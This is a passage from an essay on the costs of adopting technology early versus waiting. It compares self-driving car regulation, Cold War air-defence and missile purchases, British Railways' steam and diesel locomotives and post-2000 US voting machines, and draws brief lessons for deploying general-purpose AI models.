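In the invented example, early release is better unless the chance of a 25-year ban is above about 56%. For a shorter ban, the threshold is even higher. Events so far suggest that the real chance is much lower. Uber stopped testing for months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and it sold its self-driving unit two years later. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding. In both cases, other companies carried on. Waymo kept its California permits after Cruise lost its own,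 and has driven the great majority of its miles since then.

The public and its regulators have mostly punished the company at fault, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to a worse crash. Waymo now dominates the American market, so a ban on Waymo would come much closer to a ban on the technology than the suspension of Cruise did. If a Waymo car killed several children getting off a school bus, after a recall that was supposed to prevent it, officials might restrict more than freeway driving.

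Opponents of waiting reply that people die in the meantime. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, said in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on the roads the year before and asked how many more would die if the country waited for perfect cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its article *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect flawless machines while quietly accepting what human drivers do.

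Adkins is right about the double standard, but Rosekind's number greatly overstates the harm of delay. Waiting loses only the lives that the cars would have saved, and that number depends on how many cars there are. Pausing a few thousand taxis for a month to repair a known fault might allow a handful of serious crashes, while keeping good cars off the road for 20 years could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. The reply is therefore a strong argument against waiting as long as in RAND's late scenario, but a weak one against a short, specific restriction like California's, which also makes a backlash less likely.

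### What an AI developer can borrow

The closest parallel to a self-driving car is an AI model that takes over a defined task with a recorded outcome, such as reading mammograms, where radiologists' past results provide the human baseline. As with cars, the average person who does the task is a fair baseline only if the software replaces average work.

A general-purpose model has no unit of use comparable to the mile driven. Its developer can count how often people use it, but one use may be writing a poem and the next attacking a hospital's network. Many of the harms happen where the developer can't see them, whereas a crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness. For some abilities, such as finding thousands of software flaws in a month, there is also no human baseline.

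The worst outcomes also differ in size. An ordinary car crash kills a few people, so a regulator can let cars learn from their mistakes and still save lives overall. That isn't true of a model that could help someone cause an epidemic. RAND's calculations also leave out deliberate attacks. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* reports that the study did not consider terrorists turning the cars into weapons, and quotes Groves saying that the cars would need very strong safeguards against hacking. Misuse is one of the main dangers of a frontier model, and unlike road hazards such as construction zones, the people behind it change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

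Copies of the same software share the same faults, both in self-driving cars and in frontier AI. On November 5, three Waymos drove into the same closure, which three human drivers would have been less likely to do. Similarly, millions of people using one model can get the same bad answer on the same day, so an average error rate understates how bad a single day can be.

AI developers could probably copy California's treatment of Waymo more easily than RAND's thresholds. The DMV judged one kind of road at a time and withdrew permission only for that kind. OpenAI did something similar with the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, but this approach works only if the developer can stop users from using the restricted functions.

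## Air defence and missiles: systems superseded as they entered service

California could ban Waymo from its freeways in a day, but a government can't replace a missile silo or a radar network that quickly. In three Cold War decisions, the United States spent billions of dollars on systems that were out of date before, or within a few years of, entering service. Costs are in dollars of the time and cover different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

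| System | Commitment | In service | What happened next | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, a defence against bombers | First production contract, February 1954 | First centre July 1958, complete in 1963 | Missiles had become the main threat by 1963 | About $8 billion |
| Atlas, a long-range missile | Plan for first squadrons, November 1956 | October 1959 | Retired in 1965 | $2.7 billion planned for 1958–64 |
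| Titan I, a long-range missile | Same plan | 1962 | Retired in 1965 | $3.2 billion planned for 1958–64 |
| Safeguard, a defence against missiles | Senate vote, August 1969 | Partly April 1975, fully October 1975 | Closed in February 1976 | Nearly $6 billion |

### SAGE and the Soviet bombers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and had aircraft that could reach the United States across the Arctic. A committee led by the physicist George Valley found that bombers flying low could slip between the widely spaced American radars. Closing the gaps would take so many radars that only a computer could combine their reports in time. Computer manufacturers dismissed Valley as a crackpot when he asked them for one, but he found a suitable machine, Whirlwind, under construction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

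The Air Force tested the idea before buying it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, set up to develop the system, describes a demonstration with one radar in 1950, a study by 28 scientists in 1951 and a working trial network around Cape Cod by September 1953. IBM received its first production contract five months later.

The full network, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), had 24 direction centres. Radars sent their readings to each centre by telephone line, and a computer there tracked aircraft and guided fighters towards them. Each computer weighed 250 tons and used about 49,000 vacuum tubes. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Computer Museum History Center, 1998) puts SAGE's cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars, and Lincoln Laboratory says it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

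Delaying SAGE was possible in 1954 but looked dangerous. The Air Force had completed a new set of radar stations in 1952, but people still had to plot aircraft by hand. Under its 1953 plan, its first intercontinental missile would not enter service until 1965. If Soviet engineers needed about as long, bombers would remain the main danger for another decade. SAGE's designers had considered transistors and found them not ready for large-scale use, so waiting would have allowed better computers, but the country would have had to rely on hand plotting in the meantime.

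In October 1957, nine months before the first SAGE centre opened, the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit with a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. The Air Force still completed the network in 1963. By then, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles. SAGE couldn't stop ballistic missiles, and its direction centres were large buildings above ground, so a few missiles could have destroyed them before any bombers arrived.

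The Chicago Boyz blog post *The Baroque Computers of the Apocalypse* disputes the claim that Sputnik made SAGE obsolete, and points out that the system ran until 1984. Soviet bombers still existed, and without an air defence they would have had an easy route to American cities. A half-built system would also have left gaps for them to fly through. These are good reasons to keep an air defence, but they don't show that SAGE was worth completing at its full price.

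SAGE might also not have worked well. In the first system tests over Boston, in 1955 and 1956, 24 of 62 interceptors reached their targets. Lincoln Laboratory reports that by 1957 the Cape Cod network could guide interceptors to almost every target, as long as the attackers didn't exceed its capacity. A real attack might well have exceeded it, and large exercises in the early 1960s suggested that the defences would have intercepted only about a quarter of the bombers.

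In a student thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital*, Rozee (2015) goes further and claims that SAGE "never worked" because bombers could easily have jammed its radars. Jamming was a real danger, and in 1956 Lincoln Laboratory began work on an experimental radar to test ways of resisting it. But "never worked" is too strong, because nobody can know how SAGE would have performed in a war.

### The computer industry that SAGE left behind

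A better argument for SAGE is that it advanced civilian computing. Whirlwind's original memory was slow and kept failing. Jay Forrester, who led the project, replaced it with a grid of tiny magnetic rings, called core memory. The computer's speed doubled, and the average time between memory failures rose from two hours to two weeks. Almost every computer used core memory until 1974.

The project also needed far more programmers than existed. RAND started work on SAGE's software in April 1955, and within about 20 months its programming division had 1,000 people, more than the rest of RAND. The division became a separate company, which trained many of the country's early programmers. Lincoln Laboratory credits the SAGE contract with helping to turn IBM from a maker of business machines into the world's largest computer manufacturer. IBM then used what it had learned to build Sabre, American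 Airlines' reservation system, which similarly had to give operators in many places the same up-to-date information.

This is strong evidence that the research was worthwhile, but weaker evidence that all the centres were worth building. Core memory was running in Whirlwind six months before IBM's first production contract, and IBM was selling a commercial computer that used it in 1955, three years before the first centre opened. The Air Force could have got that benefit from the Cape Cod trial alone. The growth of IBM's factories and the programming workforce depended more on the full order, but a government that wanted a computer industry could probably have bought one for less than $8 billion.

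### Atlas, Titan I and the missile that replaced them

Planners knew that a replacement for the Atlas and Titan I intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) was coming, and roughly when. Both missiles used liquid oxygen, which crews had to load shortly before launch. A Titan I crew also had to raise the missile out of its silo on an elevator, and the whole sequence took about 15 minutes, according to the U.S. Space Force. Their successor, Minuteman, used solid fuel and could stand ready in its silo for years.

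In a memorandum of February 1958, U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958), a general described Atlas and Titan as "expensive and complex" and expected Minuteman to begin replacing them in 1963. No Atlas was yet in service. He recommended the following force anyway:

| Missiles by fiscal year | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | Spending, 1958–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 | $2.7 billion |
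| Titan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 110 | 110 | $3.2 billion |
| Minuteman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | $1.6 billion |

The Air Force was therefore asking for $5.9 billion for missiles it expected to start replacing within five years. On these figures, which include development, an Atlas or a Titan cost about $30 million and a Minuteman about $4 million. The Minuteman estimate may have been too low, but in December 1961 McNamara (1961), then defence secretary, still put the initial investment for each additional Minuteman at about $4 million, excluding development.

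Waiting for Minuteman would have saved most of that money but left the United States without any ICBMs until 1963. In 1958, soon after Sputnik, many officials feared that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by then. American intelligence concluded only in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States would still have had a large bomber force, and missile submarines from late 1960. But a planner in 1958 couldn't be sure that the bombers would survive a surprise attack, so a few dozen missiles were a reasonable precaution.

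That argument is much stronger for Atlas than for Titan. The first Atlas went on alert on October 31, 1959, according to Hallsell's *The ICBM turns 60*. The numbers planned for each year to 1962 add up to 200 missile-years of service from Atlas before replacement began, and only 60 from Titan. The planned cost per missile-year was about $13 million for Atlas and $54 million for Titan.

According to the National Park Service, the Eisenhower administration started Titan in 1955 in case Atlas ran into delays. Once Atlas was in service, Titan needed another justification. The Air Force Ballistic Missile Division had already supplied one in March 1958, arguing that Titan could carry a heavier warhead against well-protected targets and that continued improvement would keep it from becoming obsolete.

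The point about the warhead was correct, but the improvements came in a different missile. In 1959 the Air Force approved Titan II, which could be stored with its fuel on board and fired from inside its silo. It went into 54 new silos, so the Titan I sites could use almost none of the improvements. A Brookings study of what American nuclear weapons cost reports that the 18 Titan I complexes cost an average of $44.4 million each in 1996 dollars, or about $800 million in total for sites that were on alert for three years. Minuteman's silos were a much better investment, because later versions of the missile could use them.

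Delay made Titan I a worse purchase. *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a November 1956 plan to have four squadrons each of Atlas and Titan in place by March 1961. Titan I arrived in 1962, a few months before Minuteman and about a year before Titan II. The Air Force could have finished developing Titan I and applied the lessons to Titan II without building the 18 Titan I launch complexes. It would then have had 54 fewer missiles for about a year. That year included the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when nearly all American ICBMs were Atlases and Titans. Those missiles may have helped to deter a Soviet attack, though the Atlases and the bombers would have been in place even without Titan I.

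Once the silos were built, officials had to decide how long to keep the missiles. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a one-year delay in the decision to retire Atlas. In his *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, August 7*, he argued that the government had already made the major expenditures and that the Soviets had to aim weapons at every site. He was right that only future costs should count, but those were high. Atlas needed large crews, and explosions during fuelling destroyed four of its silos, according to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *The ICBM turns 60*. By 1964, officials expected retiring Titan I and the older Atlases to save about $240 million over five years, enough to buy about 60 Minutemen at McNamara's price.

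The 1958 memorandum proposed using surplus missiles to launch spacecraft, and the Air Force Global Strike Command reports that refurbished Atlas missiles did so for nearly 20 years. A buyer who expects a short service life can reduce the loss by planning a second use from the start, as the Air Force did.

### Safeguard, finished on time and closed

The United States waited years before buying a missile defence. In 1961 the Army proposed to protect 27 cities with a system called Nike-Zeus. McNamara records in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* that the government approved its development but refused to deploy it because it wasn't effective enough. The delay led to a better design, with radars that could follow many more targets and a second, faster missile to catch warheads that got past the first.

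President Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967 and ordered a small missile defence system against a possible Chinese attack. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) attributes this partly to Johnson's fear that Republicans would accuse him of neglecting missile defence in the 1968 election. In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard, moved it away from the cities and made its main job protecting Minuteman silos from a Soviet attack, though the equipment hardly changed. In August the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard, and the vice president's vote saved it.

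Using the Nixon archives, Spinardi shows how little confidence officials had in the system:

- In March 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him that Safeguard could protect Minuteman only against very limited attacks.
- An Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles, out of a force of 1,000, from an all-out attack.
- After a Pentagon review in late 1969, Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn warned that critics could read it as conceding that the defence of Minuteman would be obsolete within three to four years of deployment.
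- In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, said the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

The Pentagon review gave a more optimistic estimate than the Army. It expected that with four sites, 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads, but it also concluded that about 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the defence. Much of the weakness came from the system's change of purpose. Each site depended on one large, vulnerable radar, which had seemed acceptable when the threat was a handful of Chinese missiles.

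The government could therefore have waited at little military risk, and talks with the Soviet Union on limiting such weapons gave it a good reason to wait. The talks opened in November 1969, three months after the Senate vote. The resulting 1972 treaty allowed each country two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one.

Nixon later claimed that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. If so, it may have been useful without ever protecting a missile. Spinardi found no definitive evidence either way, but he doubts that bargaining was the only purpose, because Nixon kept pressing for a defence of the whole population that Congress was unlikely to accept. The claim also doesn't explain why the government spent three more years finishing the North Dakota site after the treaty was signed.

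By February 1974 the defence secretary had told Congress that Safeguard would run at full capacity for only a year. The site became fully operational on October 1, 1975, the date set four years earlier, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977). Another Army history records it as three days early. On October 2 the House voted to close the site. According to Brookings, Army officials had already planned to close it the following July, so Congress brought the date forward by only a few months.

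The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978) reports that Safeguard had also met its objectives in 47 of 54 system tests. A project can keep to its schedule, pass most of its tests and still be a bad purchase if the tests don't resemble the job. Few of the people involved thought that Safeguard's tests resembled a large nuclear attack.

The loss could have been bigger, since Nixon's full plan called for up to 12 sites at an expected cost of $10.3 billion, including operations. Congress approved sites a few at a time, and the Army completed only one. Opponents had feared that the first site would make the rest impossible to stop. Spinardi argues that this didn't happen because no contract or international agreement bound the government to continue, and because the Army and Bell Laboratories had lost interest. One of the radars the Army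 had built also stayed in use, providing early warning of attacks.

### Better versions, new threats and changes of policy

These systems lost their value in three different ways, and a buyer needs a different precaution against each.

Minuteman was a better version of the missiles it replaced. This is the easiest kind of change to plan for, because engineers can often foresee the next version, as the Air Force did in 1958. The buyer can order fewer of the first version, or build sites that will also suit the second. The calculation in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which includes upgrade capture and the option value of waiting, fits such cases well.

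The threat facing SAGE shifted from bombers towards missiles. Faster computers would have helped it stop bombers but not missiles, so even capturing every upgrade would not have solved the problem. Waiting helps only if the buyer will learn what the next threat is, and an opponent may choose that threat after seeing what the buyer has built. A buyer can ask beforehand what the system would still be worth if the opponent switched weapons. SAGE could still defend against the remaining bombers, which was worth something but probably much less than the Air Force had expected in 1954.

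A change of policy ended Safeguard's prospects of growing into a national defence. The best protection against such a change is to wait for a scheduled decision, such as the end of treaty talks, or to commit in stages that are cheap to cancel. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new AI models deals only with better versions, but a change of policy forced the department to replace Claude.

The categories overlap. Safeguard would have struggled against the growing number of Soviet warheads even without a treaty, and SAGE's vacuum tubes were out of date soon after the first centre opened. The main cause of each system's obsolescence still matters, because buying later would have spared the Air Force the cost of Titan I's silos but would not have made SAGE useful against missiles.

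### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

These systems are well known partly because they were superseded so quickly, so they are not evidence of how often early purchases fail. Suppose a government buys 100 systems early. A historian who picks three that were obsolete within five years will find three failures, whether 10 or 90 of the 100 became obsolete that quickly. The same caution applies to civil purchases such as steam locomotives and voting machines.

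Minuteman was also an early purchase, and its silos stayed useful for decades. Waiting worked best with Nike-Zeus, which McNamara refused to deploy, but a system that was never deployed attracts less attention than one that closed within months of opening. A fair comparison of buying early and waiting must also include delays that left a country exposed.

A better sample would include decisions regardless of how they turned out. Volmar (2019) notes in *The Computer in the Garbage Can* that the Air Force began developing nearly two dozen computerised command systems in the late 1950s, most of them descended in some way from SAGE. A historian could count how many of these were still useful five and ten years after they entered service. That would give a failure rate for one kind of system in one period, which SAGE, Titan I and Safeguard alone cannot provide.

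## Steam locomotives and voting machines: public purchases soon replaced

British Railways and many American states also bought equipment that they soon replaced, although neither faced an enemy that could change its weapons. British Railways built 999 steam locomotives to new standard designs between 1951 and 1960, then ran its last main-line steam train on August 11, 1968. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, many states bought electronic voting machines that gave voters no paper record to check, and later paid to replace them. British Railways stayed with an old technology too long, while the states adopted a new one too soon. These two cases, like the missiles, don't show how often such purchases fail.

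### Why British Railways chose steam

When the government nationalised the railways in 1948, they had more than 20,000 locomotives, nearly all of them steam. American railways had been buying diesels in large numbers since the 1930s. Robert Riddles, who was responsible for British Railways' locomotives, nevertheless developed 12 standard steam designs. In November 1950 he defended steam to fellow engineers by comparing prices, which Steamindex's *Journal Institution of Locomotive Engineers* summarises:

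| Locomotive | Price | Horsepower for pulling the train | Price per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 5 steam | £16,000 | 1,200 | £13 |
| Diesel-electric | £78,000 | 1,200 | £65 |
| Gas turbine | £138,000 | 2,000 | £69 |
| Electric | £37,000 | 2,120 | £17 |

The electric locomotive looks cheap because its price leaves out the wires and power supply. Riddles also ignored how much more work a diesel could do in a day.

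A low purchase price mattered because the railways were short of money and steel. In *A signal failure?*, a thesis on railway management, Buttle (2008) reports that the government cut the railways' capital spending by £3 million in 1951 and by about £6 million in each of the next two years because of rearmament for the Korean War. Steam also suited the skills of the workshops and crews. Steam locomotives burned British coal, whereas diesels needed imported oil, which the steam engineer Sir William Stanier raised as an objection to diesels in December 1950.

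Many engineers also expected electric trains to take over eventually, which made diesels look like an expensive stopgap. In *Relative Merits of Steam, Electric, and Diesel Traction*, Rudgard predicted nationwide electrification in the long term. According to Steamindex, S. B. Warder, British Railways' chief electrical engineer, thought the technical and economic case for electrification was excellent but the times were "not propitious". One critic of his paper cited an estimate of nearly £1,000 million for electrifying the main lines.

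These reasons were respectable in 1948, but some were weaker than they looked. Coal was itself scarce, and an engineer who heard Warder's paper estimated that electrifying the whole network could save 8 million tons of it a year. Labour was scarce too, and few people wanted to shovel coal on a hot, dirty footplate. Buttle argues that the managers should have given this problem more weight.

According to Steamindex, E. S. Cox, who helped design the new engines, concluded that they equalled their immediate predecessors but were not materially better. Seven of the 12 types were essentially older designs with alterations. British Railways could have kept building the old designs until it was ready to change to something better.

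### A third of a working life

British Railways expected a steam locomotive to last about 40 years. If all 999 standard engines had run until the last day of steam in 1968, they would have served about 13 or 14 years on average, assuming each class was built at a steady rate. British Railways withdrew most of them earlier, and fewer than 60 were left by the end of 1967. The last one built, finished in March 1960, could have served eight years at most.

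Steam engines were so cheap that one with a short life could still be a good purchase. The railways' Eastern Region planned to replace 240 steam engines with 160 diesels, so one diesel would do the work of one and a half steam engines. At Riddles's prices, a diesel that lasted 30 years cost £2,600 a year. One and a half steam engines cost £24,000, so they were cheaper per year if they lasted more than about nine years. On purchase price alone, an engine built in 1951 and scrapped in 1965 was therefore a reasonable buy, but one built in 1960 was not. This comparison leaves out fuel and wages, which favoured diesel, and interest, which favoured steam.

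The clearest mistake was to keep building steam locomotives after deciding to replace them. In 1955 the British Transport Commission, which owned the railways, published a plan to replace steam with diesel and electric trains. The plan would cost £1,240 million over 15 years, according to the Science Museum Group's *British Transport Commission*. Under the plan, a new steam engine would work for 15 years at most. Yet the railway workshops built 174 more in 1955, 138 in 1956 and 144 in 1957, partly because they couldn't switch quickly to diesels.

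If the average standard engine cost as much as a Class 5 did in 1950, all 999 cost about £16 million, or somewhat more after inflation. They lost about two thirds of their expected working lives, which wasted roughly £11 million, and the change to diesel wasted more than that.

### Diesels bought before the trials finished

In late 1955 the Commission ordered 141 diesels of ten types from six manufacturers, sensibly planning to try them for three years before choosing. But the railways' losses were growing, and the Commission hoped modernisation would end them, so it placed large orders before it had the trial results. Between 1957 and 1962 it acquired 1,668 main-line diesels.

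Some types lasted for decades, while others were withdrawn sooner than the steam engines they had replaced. The first four in this table came from the original trial scheme.

| Type of diesel | Number built | Built | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham Railway Carriage and Wagon, 1,160 horsepower | 47 | 1958–59 | 1972–94 |
| British Thomson-Houston, 800 horsepower | 44 | 1957–61 | 1968–71 |
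| North British, 800 horsepower | 10 | 1958 | 1968 |
| North British diesel-electric, 1,000–1,100 horsepower | 58 | 1958–60 | 1967–68, apart from 20 rebuilt |
| Beyer Peacock diesel-hydraulic, 1,700 horsepower | 101 | 1961–64 | 1971–75 |

Buying only ten of the 800-horsepower North British type limited British Railways' losses. Early withdrawals were due partly to unreliability and partly to freight moving to the roads, which left the smaller diesels with less work. Hansard (1955) records a complaint in the House of Lords that the Commission had drawn up its railway plan separately from the plan for roads.

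The Commission was also a weak customer. North British delivered late, built unreliable locomotives and raised its price for 52 of them by 20%. The Commission accepted the increase because it feared the company would collapse. Buttle thinks the government's wish to support areas of high unemployment influenced the choice of North British.

In the west of England, managers wanted diesels with hydraulic transmissions, as used in Germany. They first proposed a few for trial, according to Steamindex, and the Commission approved three sets of German equipment on condition that this did not commit it further. But it soon agreed to what the managers wanted. In December 1959 one of its members, H. P. Barker, warned that many of the new diesels would be too weak for the trains in the plan. Over the next three years the Commission approved £37 million, more than twice the estimated price of all 999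 standard steam engines, for hydraulic diesels that were indeed too weak.

The diesels also had more basic faults. The boilers that heated the carriages kept failing, a problem Riddles had identified in 1952, and caused many diesels to break down in the severe winter of 1962–63. Rail Express' *Dawn of the diesels* describes a type that turned out to be too heavy for the freight trains it was meant to pull. In January 1961 a new diesel broke down while pulling the Queen's train.

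Buttle believes that British Railways could have avoided many of these problems by moving towards diesel in 1948. An earlier start would have given it more time, but the same managers might have made the same mistakes with even less money. Buttle is more persuasive when he agrees with Terry Gourvish, who wrote a history of the railways for British Railways, that a three-year trial would have prevented many of the expensive errors. The trial would also have reduced the loss on steam, since the new steam engines could have done the work while it ran.

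### Voting machines with a deadline

Florida's punch-card ballots made the result of the 2000 election hard to determine. In October 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which authorised about $3.9 billion for elections, including money to replace punch-card and lever machines. States that took the replacement money had to finish replacing the machines by the November 2004 election or, with an extension, by their first federal election of 2006. States that missed their deadline had to repay some of the money. From 2006, every polling place also needed a machine that disabled voters could use.

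Touch-screen machines met these requirements and were already on sale. Many stored votes only in electronic memory, and the act didn't require a paper record that each voter could check. The act created a commission to write new technical guidelines, but the commission didn't adopt its first set until December 2005, after many states had chosen their machines.

A grant would change the decision for the hospital in the earlier example. Without one, the hospital should buy now only if its upgrade capture is above 0.49. Suppose the government offers to pay 6 of the system's cost of 18, but only today. Buying is then worth 7 + 9ρ to the hospital and waiting is still worth 5.4, so it buys even if it can capture no later progress. If the same grant were also available tomorrow, waiting would be worth 8.1, and the hospital would buy now only if its upgrade capture were above 0.12. Most of the change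 comes from the grant itself, and the deadline removes the remaining reason to wait. The system still costs 18 in total, so an early purchase that benefits the hospital may waste public money.

Upgrade capture was probably low for paperless machines, because adding a paper record meant fitting new printers or buying different machines.

Sellers facing a deadline may also be tempted to deliver equipment before officials have approved it. In 2006 the manufacturer ES&S sold five California counties 972 voting machines of a version the state had not certified, according to ABC News' *California Challenges E-Voting Systems*. The machines cost about $5,000 each, and hundreds arrived before federal officials had certified them.

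The federal deadline wasn't the reason for every early purchase. Florida and Georgia chose touch screens before the act passed, because the 2000 election had made the old machines look intolerable.

### California's review

When San Diego introduced a $31 million voting system from the manufacturer Diebold in 2004, voting began several hours late in many precincts, according to ABC News' *California Report Slams E-Voting System Security*.

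In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, asked the University of California to review the state's voting systems. Some teams read the machines' source code, others tried to break into the machines, and others studied their documentation and how well disabled voters could use them, according to the secretary of state's *Top-to-Bottom Review*. Government Technology reports that the teams found security weaknesses in every system they tested, but that good procedures could reduce some of the risk.

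Bowen had little time to decide, because the governor had moved the presidential primary forward to February 5, 2008, and counties were entitled to six months' notice if they had to stop using a machine. Just before midnight on August 3, 2007, she withdrew approval from the Diebold, Sequoia and Hart systems and then approved them again with conditions. Friedman reports in *US Elections* that the conditions for Diebold and Sequoia limited each polling place to one touch screen, mainly for disabled voters, and required a full hand count of that machine's paper records.

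The security expert Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, complained that companies faced no penalty in the tests for refusing to cooperate. Bowen did penalise ES&S by withdrawing approval of its system for Los Angeles County because the company hadn't complied with the review. She approved the system with conditions the following January.

Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma* describes many counties scrambling to work out how to hold the primary. But at least two thirds of California's voters had already used paper ballots in November 2006, so officials had an alternative. The touch screens also printed paper records that officials could count, though these records couldn't prevent an attack.

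### What the states bought next

Other states had weaker backups. In a 2006 congressional race in Florida, about 18,000 ballots cast on Sarasota County's touch screens recorded no vote for either candidate, and the official margin was 369 votes. Without paper ballots, a recount couldn't establish what those voters had wanted.

| State | Earlier machines | Replacement | In use statewide |
|---|---|---|---|
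| Florida | Touch screens in some counties from 2002 | Paper ballots read by scanners | 2008 |
| New York | Lever machines | Paper ballots read by scanners | 2010 |
| Maryland | Touch screens in some counties from 2002, statewide by 2006 | Paper ballots read by scanners | 2016 |
| Georgia | Touch screens statewide from 2002 | Touch screens that print a paper ballot | 2020 |

Florida gave up its touch screens after about six years. Georgia kept its first machines, which cost about $54 million, for more than 17 years, then spent about $107 million to replace them. By the measure used for the steam engines, Georgia got good value. But calculating years of service doesn't account for the fact that Georgia held elections all that time without paper ballots to check the electronic count.

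New York had used its lever machines since 1962 and was the last state to replace them. By missing the federal deadline, it avoided buying paperless touch screens statewide. But the Justice Department sued it in 2006, and disabled voters waited longer for suitable machines. Lever machines don't keep individual paper ballots either, so New York's elections remained hard to check during the delay.

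### Smaller orders, trials, leases and paper

The losses from staying with the old technology too long were easier to limit than those from adopting the new one too early. British Railways knew what a steam engine cost and what it could do, so its main risk was having to retire the engines some years early. The early diesels and voting machines could also fail to do their job. But the buyer of a new technology has more to gain, and some early diesels worked for more than 30 years.

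British Railways could have reduced the loss on steam by building fewer engines after 1955. The Ministry of Transport had repeatedly questioned the Commission about the costs of steam and diesel, and the Commission planned to stop building steam passenger engines after its 1956 programme. The diesels needed a proper trial, which was already the Commission's policy, but enforcing that policy required someone with the authority to refuse large orders until the trial was over.

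For voting machines, the best precaution was a paper record that voters could check. In May 2003, before many states had bought their machines, Representative Rush Holt introduced a bill to require one. Senator Bob Graham introduced another that December, but neither became law. Printers would have added to the cost and sometimes jammed, but they would have let officials recount the votes if someone later found a fault in the software. Congress could also have made the deadline depend on the new guidelines, for example by giving states two years to buy machines after the commission published them.

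Leases would have helped the counties more than the railway. A county with a three-year lease could have returned its machines when it learned of their weaknesses. The leasing company would have charged extra for that risk, and the county could have taken a high price for a short lease as a sign that the machines might soon be hard to rent to anyone else. British Railways was almost the only possible user of its standard engines, so a leasing company would have charged it nearly the full price anyway.
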